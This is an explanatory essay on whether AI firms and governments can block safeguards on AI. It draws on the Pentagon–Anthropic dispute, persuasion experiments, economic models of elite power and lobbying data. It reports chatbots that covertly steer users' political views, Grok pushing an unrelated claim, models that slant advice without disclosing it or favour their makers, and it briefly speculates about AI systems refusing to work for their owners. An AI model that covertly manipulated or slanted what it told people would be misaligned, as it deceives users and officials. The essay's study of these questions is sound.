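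The military had been using Claude in its operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", but it refused.

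On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days. The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

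The government had other means of pressure. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then lifted the limits on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials disagreed about Anthropic. In September, the Commerce Secretary said the company was "back on the right side", but a Pentagon official replied the next day that it was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

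Courts have split over the dispute. Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. Lin called the evidence "slim" and found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

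On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

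Anthropic's importance to the military did not protect it. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the military's need for "vital AI technology" during a war against a risk of financial harm to "a single private company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The court treated the importance of AI as a reason to let the government choose its suppliers freely. But the government has apparently not got Anthropic to accept the terms it wanted, despite imposing heavy costs on the company.

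The government showed that it can still discipline an AI firm, but it did so because the firm had restricted the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits, set in a private contract, covered two of the uses of AI that could most weaken people's influence over the state. The episode is therefore not clearly good news for safeguards, since a government's power over AI companies helps the public only if people can control what the government does with it.

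The case is also a poor guide to what would happen if a government confronted the whole industry. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies sell capable models. A legislature that taxed every AI company's tokens would have no other supplier to turn to, and the tax would give firms that normally compete for the same contracts a reason to work together. Together they could threaten to withhold far more investment than Anthropic could alone.

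## AI persuasion and AI systems as political actors

An AI company that wants to stop a law can donate, lobby and threaten to invest less, like any other large firm. Unlike an oil company, it may also own a product that millions of voters talk to. How much that helps depends on whether AI can change people's political views and whether people will talk politics with it for long enough.

### One open conversation

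Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues judged in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that language models could write political messages at a roughly human level. Models have since passed that level. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

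AI moved opinion by about 13 points relative to the comparison group. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and spent about eight hours researching them, moved it by 8.3 points. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, and ordinary people recruited online by 4.7. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

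AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so a firm with a weak case could still persuade people.

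Five to ten months later, AI's effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

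The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly income, that would be about 1 percentage point against 21. (The 1-point estimate has a margin of error running from −1.6 to 3.7.)

The gap arose partly because the subject rarely came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the argument, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the argument appeared, it was also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Even among people who received it, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

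Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people had last seen the covert argument days or weeks before their opinions were measured. Opinions drifted back quickly in the British experiments, so the lasting difference is probably smaller than tenfold.

Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to think it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, which gives firms a commercial reason to avoid covert persuasion. A firm could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, or train it to persuade instead of just changing its instructions, but more forceful arguments would be easier to notice. In May 2025, news outlets reported that xAI's chatbot Grok was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

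For a firm trying to stop a law, the hard part is getting voters to talk. If it drew one voter in twenty into an open conversation, and each conversation worked as well as in the experiment, it would move the overall vote by about 1 point. The covert campaign might achieve the same if every voter used the firm's chatbot for eight weeks. Either approach could decide a close referendum if the firm timed it well, but wouldn't help much with a technical rule that few voters have heard of, where firms usually do better by avoiding public attention.

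### What the powerful might do with cheap persuasion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks what people in power would want the public to believe if changing its mind became cheap. In this mathematical model, a ruling elite prefers one of two policies in each period, and its preference can change as circumstances do. It can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. Getting its way is worth H. Moving public support from p to p′ costs c(p′ − p), and each extra point costs more than the last. The elite chooses p′ to maximise:

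benefit now − c(p′ − p) + β × expected value of starting the next period at p′

The benefit now is H if the elite gets its policy and 0 if it doesn't, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how much the elite cares about the future.

For example, let H be 1 and let the cost of persuasion be 25 times the square of the shift in support. If 35% of people support the elite's policy, the elite needs another 15 points. These cost 25 × 0.15² = 0.56, which is less than H, so the elite would pay for them. Starting from 25%, the cost would be 1.56, which is too much for a single win. The largest shift the elite would pay for to get a single win is 20 points. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, that limit doubles to 40 points.

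The elite never pushes support past 50%, because the extra supporters cost money and win it nothing. It may even move opinion towards 50% when it already has a comfortable majority, since it might want the opposite policy next year and could then switch at almost no cost. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", and proves that the elite moves towards an even split in bigger steps as persuasion gets cheaper. (Polarisation here means only that people disagree, not that they hate each other.)

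Suppose instead that two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. If the first leaves the public evenly split, the second can overturn its policy without persuading anyone. So the first may prefer to push support up to 70%, because its rival would then have to move opinion by 20 points and wouldn't find it worthwhile. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions, since the first elite may itself want the other policy later. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, deterring the rival takes 90% support. If it gets much cheaper than that, no majority is large enough to deter the rival, and in Kunievsky's simulations both elites go back to favouring an even split.

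A firm that wants to block a token tax is more like one of the two rivals than like the single elite. It will still oppose the tax next year, so it doesn't benefit from being able to shift public opinion in either direction. It would rather make public opposition so widespread that reformers can't afford to reverse it. Very cheap persuasion would make this harder for the firm if reformers had it too.

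The model also assumes that opinions don't shift back after someone changes them. In the British experiments, about 85% of AI's effect wore off within months, which would make any lock expensive to maintain. The American experiment suggests that AI has cut the cost of writing an argument much more than the cost of getting people to read it.

### Machine-written comments

Officials are easier to reach than voters, because US agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules and respond to significant comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to federal agencies from 2016 to 2026 and used AI to match them to the rules they discussed. Agencies adopted wording from about 11% of the comments matched to provisions they changed, and from 26% of those matched to provisions they added. This gives people who want to influence rules a reason to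 send comments, including fake ones.

The best-documented recent case comes from Southern California, where air regulators voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules to phase down gas heaters. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the regulators had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A public affairs consultant with ties to the gas industry had hired CiviClick, a firm that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed sending a comment, and three knew nothing about the comments sent in their names.

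The rules would have passed if two board members had voted the other way. In a sponsored article, the consultant said that the emails made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but a consultant has every reason to boast in such an article. The local gas utility and its allies had also been getting mayors to oppose the rules, so nobody can say how much difference the emails made by themselves.

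It isn't clear that AI wrote them either. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign. Elsewhere, two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders hadn't written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that had come through Speak4, another platform with AI features. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says the Common Sense Coalition, organised by the Bay Area Council, was behind that campaign.

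Impersonation is well documented in these cases, but AI authorship is not. Mass campaigns also predate current AI, and produced many of the 25 million comments that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, received on its internet rules in 2017. Industry groups also pay to recruit real supporters. AI may matter mainly because it can word every message differently, so that officials can't spot a campaign by looking for copies. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have agencies label mass comments and adopt policies for computer-generated ones.

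In ordinary proceedings, AI seems to do more modest work. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two technical FCC proceedings through detection software, which classed only two as fully AI-generated. In a filing by the satellite company Embratel TVSAT, the software found little sign of AI in the arguments about foreign ownership and a lot in the more formulaic sections. That resembles a lawyer saving time. (Claude wrote the institute's post about all this.)

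### AI systems as advisers

AI could also hinder a safeguard without anyone running a campaign, if officials rely on it for advice. At least seven US federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it, the Associated Press reported.

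AI advice isn't always neutral. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six AI models choose sides on 220 contested questions, then posed the same questions as a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking it through. On public policy, three models mostly went along with the user, Grok 4.6 tended to push the side it had chosen earlier, and the other two gave no verdict about 88% of the time. Across all topics, the models gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies when they had chosen the opposite side, and in 16% when they had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, they didn't disclose a view of their own.

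Several of these models could therefore strengthen an official's existing view of a safeguard, whether for or against. A bias that favoured the same interests whoever asked would be more worrying. Spangher and colleagues had AI models write comments on 558 sets of proposed rules and checked which real commenters they agreed with. Most models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labour unions. For GPT-4o mini, agreement was 68% with government commenters and 38% with unions. For the stronger GPT-5, it was 68% with industry and 61% with unions, so the gap may be closing as models improve. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in only 5% of its points, compared with 30% for people, so an agency that used it to predict public reaction would greatly underestimate resistance.

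Some models also favour the companies that made them. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers than on other companies, but those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this. In one example, which Finke and Casper chose because it was unusually favourable, DeepSeek's model was given a story about OpenAI accusing DeepSeek of improperly harvesting OpenAI's data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, the model answered no and brought up the lawsuits against OpenAI. The bias is too subtle to notice in a single conversation, and Finke and Casper can't tell whether any company intended it.

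The claim that any of this blocks laws is still conjecture. For that to happen, officials would have to ask an AI system about a safeguard, get a slanted answer and act on it without hearing from anyone else. None of these studies followed an official's decision. There also seems to be no documented case of an AI system opposing a law on its own initiative. The risk would grow if governments used a few companies' models for most of their drafting and analysis, including on bills about those companies.

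### When reformers have the same tools

Reformers can use AI too, and they may gain more from it, because firms could already afford good lawyers. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people write public comments with and without AI. AI made writing easier for people at every level of education and raised the quality ratings of their comments, but it didn't improve their understanding of the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

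To cancel out, the two sides would need similar reach as well as similar AI models. In Kunievsky's model, both elites pay the same price to move opinion. Suppose instead that a firm pays a quarter of what reformers pay, because it owns the chatbot or can afford the advertising. In the earlier example, the firm could push support for a tax from 50% to just under 30% for about a quarter of what winning is worth to it. Undoing that shift would cost reformers more than winning is worth to them.

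Equal access also depends on the companies that supply the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could decide which positions their AI will argue for, which would give them influence even if every campaigner had the same subscription. It would be easy to notice if a company blocked its model from arguing for a token tax, but it might be harder to notice if the model argued for the tax slightly less well. Reformers could, however, switch to a competitor's model or run one themselves.

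A contest between equally matched sides can still favour the side that wants nothing to change. If both sides send 20,000 emails and officials stop believing any of them, a proposed rule loses support it may need to pass, while its opponents need only delay it. The Southern California regulators sent their heater rules back to a committee and had set no date for returning to them when Takemura reported on the case.

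## Formal models of when the powerful block reform

Firms and governments that could fight a safeguard may still let it pass, because fighting can leave them worse off than giving way. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built three models that bear on this choice, partly to explain why some nineteenth-century elites shared power and others held on to it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited their work on why institutions persist and change in its background paper for that year's economics prize. None of the three papers is about AI, so applying them to AI requires guessing how it would change the models' parameters.

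### Promises made under threat

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, describe a country with a rich elite, which governs, and a poor majority without the vote. Each year, both sides first learn how much of the country's wealth a revolt would destroy. In some years it would destroy everything, so the poor don't revolt. In other years it would destroy only part. The elite then either gives the poor the vote permanently or stays in charge and chooses how much to tax itself for their benefit. Last, the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing.

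When the poor threaten to revolt, the elite can offer them money. But the poor know the payments will stop once the threat passes, so a promise to keep paying isn't credible. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because a poor majority can then set taxes every year, including years when it couldn't revolt. The elite would rather make occasional payments than lose control of taxes for good, so it extends the vote only when payments wouldn't be enough to prevent a revolt.

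A simplified version with invented numbers shows when money is enough to prevent a revolt. Suppose a revolt is worth 30 a year to citizens, and the elite can pay them at most 50 in any one year. The original model also has a ceiling, because people facing very high taxes switch to work that the government can't tax. Suppose too that the elite pays only in years with a threat, and that nobody minds waiting for money. If threats occur in eight years out of ten, citizens can get up to 40 a year on average, which is more than a revolt is worth. The elite needs to pay only 37.5 in each of those eight years, since that averages 30 a year. If threats occur in only two years out of ten, citizens can get at most 10 a year on average, and they would rather revolt.

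If citizens can organise a revolt in fewer than 60% of years (0.6 × 50 = 30), the elite can prevent one only by changing the institutions to give them the vote. Citizens would then take 50 every year and have no reason to revolt. If a revolt were worth nothing to citizens, the elite would concede nothing, however often citizens could organise one.

More generally, payments are enough if

M × (1 − β(1 − q)) ≥ R

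where R is what a revolt is worth per year, M is the largest possible payment, q is the share of years with a threat, and β, between 0 and 1, is how much citizens value next year compared with this one. In the toy case β is 1. If it were 0.9, the dividing line would fall from 60% to about 56%, because less patient citizens give more weight to the payment in front of them.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who can almost always threaten the elite get money instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while its old elite kept control. Britain and France, where labour movements were weaker, extended the vote.

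The original proof contained a mistake, for which Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, issued a correction. Just below the dividing line, citizens who expect to get the vote soon may accept money for now, which tempts the elite to put off granting it. In the corrected version, as Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, explains, the elite in this zone sometimes grants the vote and sometimes gambles, and revolts occasionally break out. (The toy case makes that temptation especially strong, because its citizens don't mind waiting.)

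Citizens could also make the elite's promises more credible by threatening to revolt at the next opportunity if the elite breaks its word. The elite could then promise some payments in quiet years too, and would less often need to grant the vote. But the 2000 paper shows that if opportunities to revolt are rare enough, such promises still aren't credible enough to replace the vote.

### What AI could do to the bargain

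In a rich democracy, where few people expect an armed revolution, "revolt" in the model can stand for anything people could do to harm those in power, such as a general strike. A safeguard for human influence takes the place of the vote. The rest is inferred from the model.

Suppose threats occur in 30% of years, so that payments can average at most 15. As long as a revolt is worth 30, the elite has to offer institutions. If surveillance and automated policing cut its value to 10, the elite can instead give citizens handouts of about 33 in each threat year. If its value falls to zero, citizens get nothing. This example illustrates the closing-window argument. It also suggests that people could lose the chance to win anything permanent while they are still receiving payments, and so might not notice.

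Rarer threats have a different effect from weaker ones. If surveillance cut the share of years with a threat from 70% to 50%, but a revolt were still worth 30, the elite could no longer prevent one with payments alone. A moderate loss of leverage would then improve the prospects for a lasting safeguard, contrary to the closing-window argument. The prospects would worsen again only if threats became very rare, since the elite concedes nothing in a year without one. Evidence from China suggests that facial recognition makes protests less common, but doesn't show whether the remaining protests are less dangerous to the government.

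AI wealth could also make an elite either more or less likely to share power. An elite able to pay 150 instead of 50 could prevent revolt without sharing power, even if revolt were a threat in only 20% of years. But people would also have more to seize by revolting, unless the owners could disable their AI systems before losing them.

Acemoglu adds another option, paying for repression. In the toy case with threats in 30% of years, granting the vote costs the elite 50 every year. If crushing a threat costs 200, repression averages 60 a year, so the elite prefers to grant the vote. Halving that cost with AI would lower the average to 30, and the elite would choose repression. In Acemoglu's version, inequality also makes elites readier to repress, because poor voters would tax them more heavily. AI could therefore make repression more tempting if it increases inequality, as well as by lowering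 the cost.

*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) restates the 2000 argument as part of a theory of why capitalism survives its crises. In this theory, elites redistribute just enough to prevent a revolt, and only institutions make their promises believable after the danger has passed. Ova's examples include the ten billion euros France offered in response to the 2018 and 2019 protests.

Ova also estimates how long the danger of revolt lasts. In this theory, people consider revolting when their living standards drop sharply below what they are used to, and they lose interest as they adjust. Surveys of life satisfaction suggest that half of this adjustment takes 1.4 to 3.1 years. If the drop is eight times the smallest one that would make people revolt, the gap between what people have and what they are used to must halve three times before the danger passes, which takes about four to nine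 years. A slow decline never leads people to consider revolting, however much they lose in total.

If that is right, gradual disempowerment may not provoke the backlash some people are relying on. A wave of layoffs might give people a few years to win safeguards, but wages falling by 1% a year might not give them any. The estimate is fragile, though. Ova concedes that feelings about income may not adjust at the same speed as willingness to revolt, and offers the revolutions of 1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989 only as illustrations, because nobody has counted the dangerous periods that passed without a revolution.

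The theory also predicts that people will struggle to coordinate when each of them sees a personalised news feed, because nobody can tell how many others have seen the same thing. Ova admits that social media increased protest in Russia, so the overall effect is uncertain.

Ova lists six kinds of evidence that would refute the theory. One is redistribution that stays unresponsive to threats for a long time, which Ova predicts would lead to instability. The closing-window argument depends on a worse case, in which the elite stops responding and suffers no consequences. For that to happen, people must lose the ability to cause instability as well as to win concessions.

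### Did fear of revolt extend the vote?

British history fits the 2000 model fairly well. Riots spread through the English countryside in 1830. The next year, the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform and said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the calmer 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but a largely hostile House of Commons saw no need. After an economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament passed an act that expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

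Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory that the threat of revolution leads rulers to extend the vote. They used data on European countries between 1820 and 1938, because a few well-chosen episodes can make almost any theory look good. They measured how threatened rulers felt by revolutions in neighbouring countries rather than unrest at home, since whatever causes domestic unrest might also cause reform. A revolution was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. That corresponds to a rise from a 5% chance of reform in a given year to about 8%. The link was stronger for countries that were geographically or linguistically close to the revolution.

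This is decent evidence that threats help bring about reform, but a revolution in a neighboring country can also spread ideas and encourage reformers inside a government. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars prompted reform. A rise from 5% to 8% leaves most of the timing of reform unexplained.

Other scholars doubt that elites gave up power mainly out of fear. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, point to divisions within the elite. A larger electorate can make it harder for politicians to win by handing out favours, and some members of the elite were paying for those favours. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, suggests that autocrats often let democracy in by mistake when they could have stopped it. If so, a powerful group might also miscalculate and let a safeguard through, though nobody can rely on that.

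Acemoglu and Robinson themselves don't think fear of revolution explains why British women got the vote. Suffragettes bombed railway stations, but they never came close to overthrowing the government. Votes for women didn't threaten the rich with much higher taxes, so changing attitudes could be enough to win them. Safeguards likewise differ greatly in how much the powerful would lose. People with little leverage might still win a right to have a human review an automated decision, even if they couldn't win a large tax on AI profits.

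### Secure rulers and threatened ones

Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that a ruler may block a change that makes the whole country richer, even though the ruler could tax the gains, because the ruler could lose power as a result of the change. In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology or institution that raises output. Citizens then decide whether to keep the ruler or bring in a rival, who would adopt the change anyway. Replacing a ruler is normally difficult, but adopting the change makes it easier because the upheaval erodes some of the ruler's advantages.

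For example, take a reform that raises output by 10%. A ruler facing strong competition might have a 60% chance of losing power by refusing it and a 50% chance by accepting it, and so accepts. With weaker competition, a ruler might be completely safe after refusing but have a 30% chance of losing power after accepting. Accepting then brings a 70% chance of 110% of current revenue, or 77% on average, so the ruler refuses. A third ruler, so entrenched that neither choice carries any risk, accepts and collects the extra 10%. (These figures assume that replacing the ruler after the reform costs, on average, nothing, 20% and 50% of output respectively, and three times as much without the reform. The actual cost varies by up to half of output in either direction.)

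Rulers are therefore most likely to block reform when they hold power comfortably but could lose it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some countries industrialised before others. Industrialisation came earlier in the United States, where political competition was strong, and in Britain and Germany, where the landed aristocracies felt secure. It came later in Russia and Austria-Hungary, where rulers controlled the political system but feared losing it. The historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that railways came to be seen in Austria-Hungary as "carriers of the dreaded revolution".

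The Russian government stopped opposing industrialisation after losing the Crimean War, because a backward country is easier to defeat. Industrialisation then brought unrest to Russian cities and contributed to the revolution of 1905, so the government's earlier fears were reasonable.

The theory's historical evidence is less convincing than its logic. Acemoglu and Robinson note that the revolutions of 1848 were as intense in Germany as in Austria-Hungary, so it is hard to see how anyone could have known in advance that German landowners would feel secure. If the main evidence that an elite felt threatened is that it blocked change, the theory can explain any country.

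Applied to AI, the model suggests that opposition to safeguards could rise and then fall as a company pulls ahead of its competitors. AI companies in close competition might accept rules that helped them win customers or government contracts. A company with a lead it could still lose would resist safeguards most. A company that nothing could dislodge could accept them without risking its position. This contradicts the idea that the chance of reform only falls.

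But this is little reassurance, because the reforms that a secure ruler accepts in the model enlarge the economy and leave the ruler in place. A dominant AI company might happily fund hospitals or support a basic income for the same reasons. A working safeguard for human influence would let people restrain or remove whoever is dominant, so no dominant actor could be secure against it.

The model also implies that elites resist losing power more than losing money. The British aristocracy supported industrialisation even though it lowered the value of their land. By the same reasoning, AI companies would resist outside control over what they build more than they would resist a tax. Foreign threats made rulers more willing to adopt railways, but competition between the United States and China could make their governments less willing to adopt any safeguard that slowed AI down.

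### Captured democracy

The 2000 model assumes that once people have the vote, nobody can take it away. France is a counterexample. It introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Even where the vote survives, elites can look for other ways to get what they want.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, therefore treat formal and actual power separately. A small elite and a much larger number of citizens compete in every period over economic policy, such as whether employers can hold wages down, and over whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. Members of the elite can spend money on lobbying, bribery or violence. Citizens could spend money too, but each of them would gain so little from winning that none bothers. Their power comes from their numbers, from luck in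 getting organised, and from an extra advantage in a democracy. The elite wins if

φ × S ≥ ω + η

where S is its total spending, φ is how much power each unit of money buys, ω is the citizens' luck, and η is their advantage from democracy, which is zero in a dictatorship.

Suppose the elite consists of five firms, and every $1 million they spend buys one unit of power. If democracy gives citizens an advantage of ten units, the firms can cancel it by each spending another $2 million. Each firm keeps spending until another dollar no longer pays for itself. The prize and the price of power are the same as under dictatorship, so the firms stop spending at the same chance of winning. They end up poorer, but economic policy is just as likely to favour them as before.

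When the elite cancels the citizens' advantage completely, a country that is a democracy today is no more likely than a dictatorship to be a democracy in the next period. If the same happened with safeguards, enacting them early would achieve little, and the fifth premise of the closing-window argument, that early safeguards survive, would be false.

However, the elite offsets the whole advantage only under rather special conditions. Money has to buy as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, and each extra unit of power has to cost the same as the last. If money buys less power in a democracy, the elite offsets only part of the advantage. Democracy then tends to last and an early victory makes later ones easier, so this is the version of the model in which acting early makes sense.

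The size of the reform matters too. When the offset is complete, giving citizens a somewhat larger advantage makes the elite more likely to win, because the elite would lose more under democracy and so spends more to avoid it. But if the advantage is so large that citizens would win even with the worst luck, the elite may give up and democracy can become permanent. Even then, the result may depend on what everyone expects, since the model also allows an outcome with the same numbers in which the elite keeps fighting.

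In an extended version of the model, ending democracy takes more power than controlling economic policy, so elites often get the policies they want while elections continue. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. Under some assumptions, elites get these policies more often in a democracy than in a dictatorship, because they spend so much trying to end democracy. Citizens may still prefer to keep democracy for the public services it provides. Hadshar imagines a similar future, in which people still vote but every candidate suits the technology companies.

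The main historical example is the American South. Former slaves gained the vote after the Civil War, but white landowners used intimidation, violence and limits on workers' movement to restore much of the old plantation economy, and took the vote away from many former slaves. Effective reform did not come for almost another century. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast this with England in 1688, when Parliament gained power over the king and reformers also abolished trading monopolies. Losing those profits gave the elite less reason to resist reform and fewer resources to resist it with.

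By inference, AI would strengthen the elite in this model in several ways. Cheaper persuasion could let each dollar buy more power. Larger profits from AI would make winning worth more, and concentrating them in fewer firms would make each firm more willing to spend. Firms that expect most of their profits in the future also have more reason to invest in politics now. In the model, each of these changes makes the elite more likely to win. AI would help the citizens mainly by giving them tools to organise, which would count as better luck in the model.

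This supports acting before the elite grows stronger, but it also suggests that small early safeguards could be wasted. A token tax would be more likely to last if the same legislature also limited what AI companies could spend on elections. The tax would lower the value of winning, and the limit would reduce the power each dollar buys.

### What the models leave out

All three models treat the elite as a single group with the same interests, but the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that powerful actors can have conflicting interests. The 2000 paper sketches one way that rivalry within the elite could create openings for reform. A middle class that governs some of the time and wants to tax the rich may give the poor the vote, because the poor want the same taxes and will outvote the rich after the middle class loses office. Similarly, an AI company that expects to fall behind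 might support strong public oversight because it would also restrain whichever company wins.

Acemoglu and Robinson don't think this happened in Britain, where most of the middle class did not want workers to vote. They also doubt that British parties extended the vote to win elections. The Conservatives under Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a modest Liberal reform in 1866, passed a more radical one in 1867, and lost the 1868 election. They think both parties expected reform and each wanted to write it. Even so, competition between the parties affected how far the reform went and which seats it changed.

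These models also leave out public opinion. They assume that citizens always know what is good for them and that a majority with the vote always chooses the taxes that benefit it most. If AI could persuade people that a strike was hopeless or a safeguard unnecessary, it would protect the elite as effectively as a police force. It would also make it harder for reformers to win by showing that they had popular support. Aidt and Franck's *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* found that Britain's 1832 reform had some popular support.

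These models don't include AI systems as players either. In the 2000 model, the poor take over the elite's property after a revolt, and whoever holds land and factories can use them. An AI system might refuse to work for new owners, or for its old ones. If owners feared losing control of their AI systems, they might want the public as an ally and offer it real power in return. That would give people a source of leverage that none of these models includes, but only if they still had something to contribute to the alliance.

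In these models, conditions vary by chance from year to year, but nobody expects ordinary people to grow permanently weaker. That may be the models' most important omission. If people expected to lose power for good, a one-off payment would no longer tempt them, and they would have a strong reason to insist on institutions while they could still threaten the elite. The elite would have an equally strong reason to stall. If it did give way, people would have to hope that the new institutions kept working after the threat that produced them had gone.

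## Industry lobbying over AI laws, 2023 to 2026

If the closing-window argument is right that AI companies are gaining the power to block safeguards, the fights over AI laws since 2023 should show some sign of it. Companies should be spending more on lobbying as they get richer, they should be blocking laws more often, and the laws that do pass should be getting weaker.

There have been only a handful of big contests over AI laws, so they provide little evidence about what companies will be able to do in 2035, but they do provide some evidence about whether the chance of reform has already started to fall.

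### What the companies spend

US companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). It spent $3 million in 2025. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, increased its spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but its totals come from the companies' own filings. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

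| Federal lobbying, $ millions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet, including Google | 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

Alphabet's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Minkin's *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums* and are higher than the totals Axios gives for Google alone. The 2026 column adds Tech Oversight's first-quarter figures to the second-quarter figures in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

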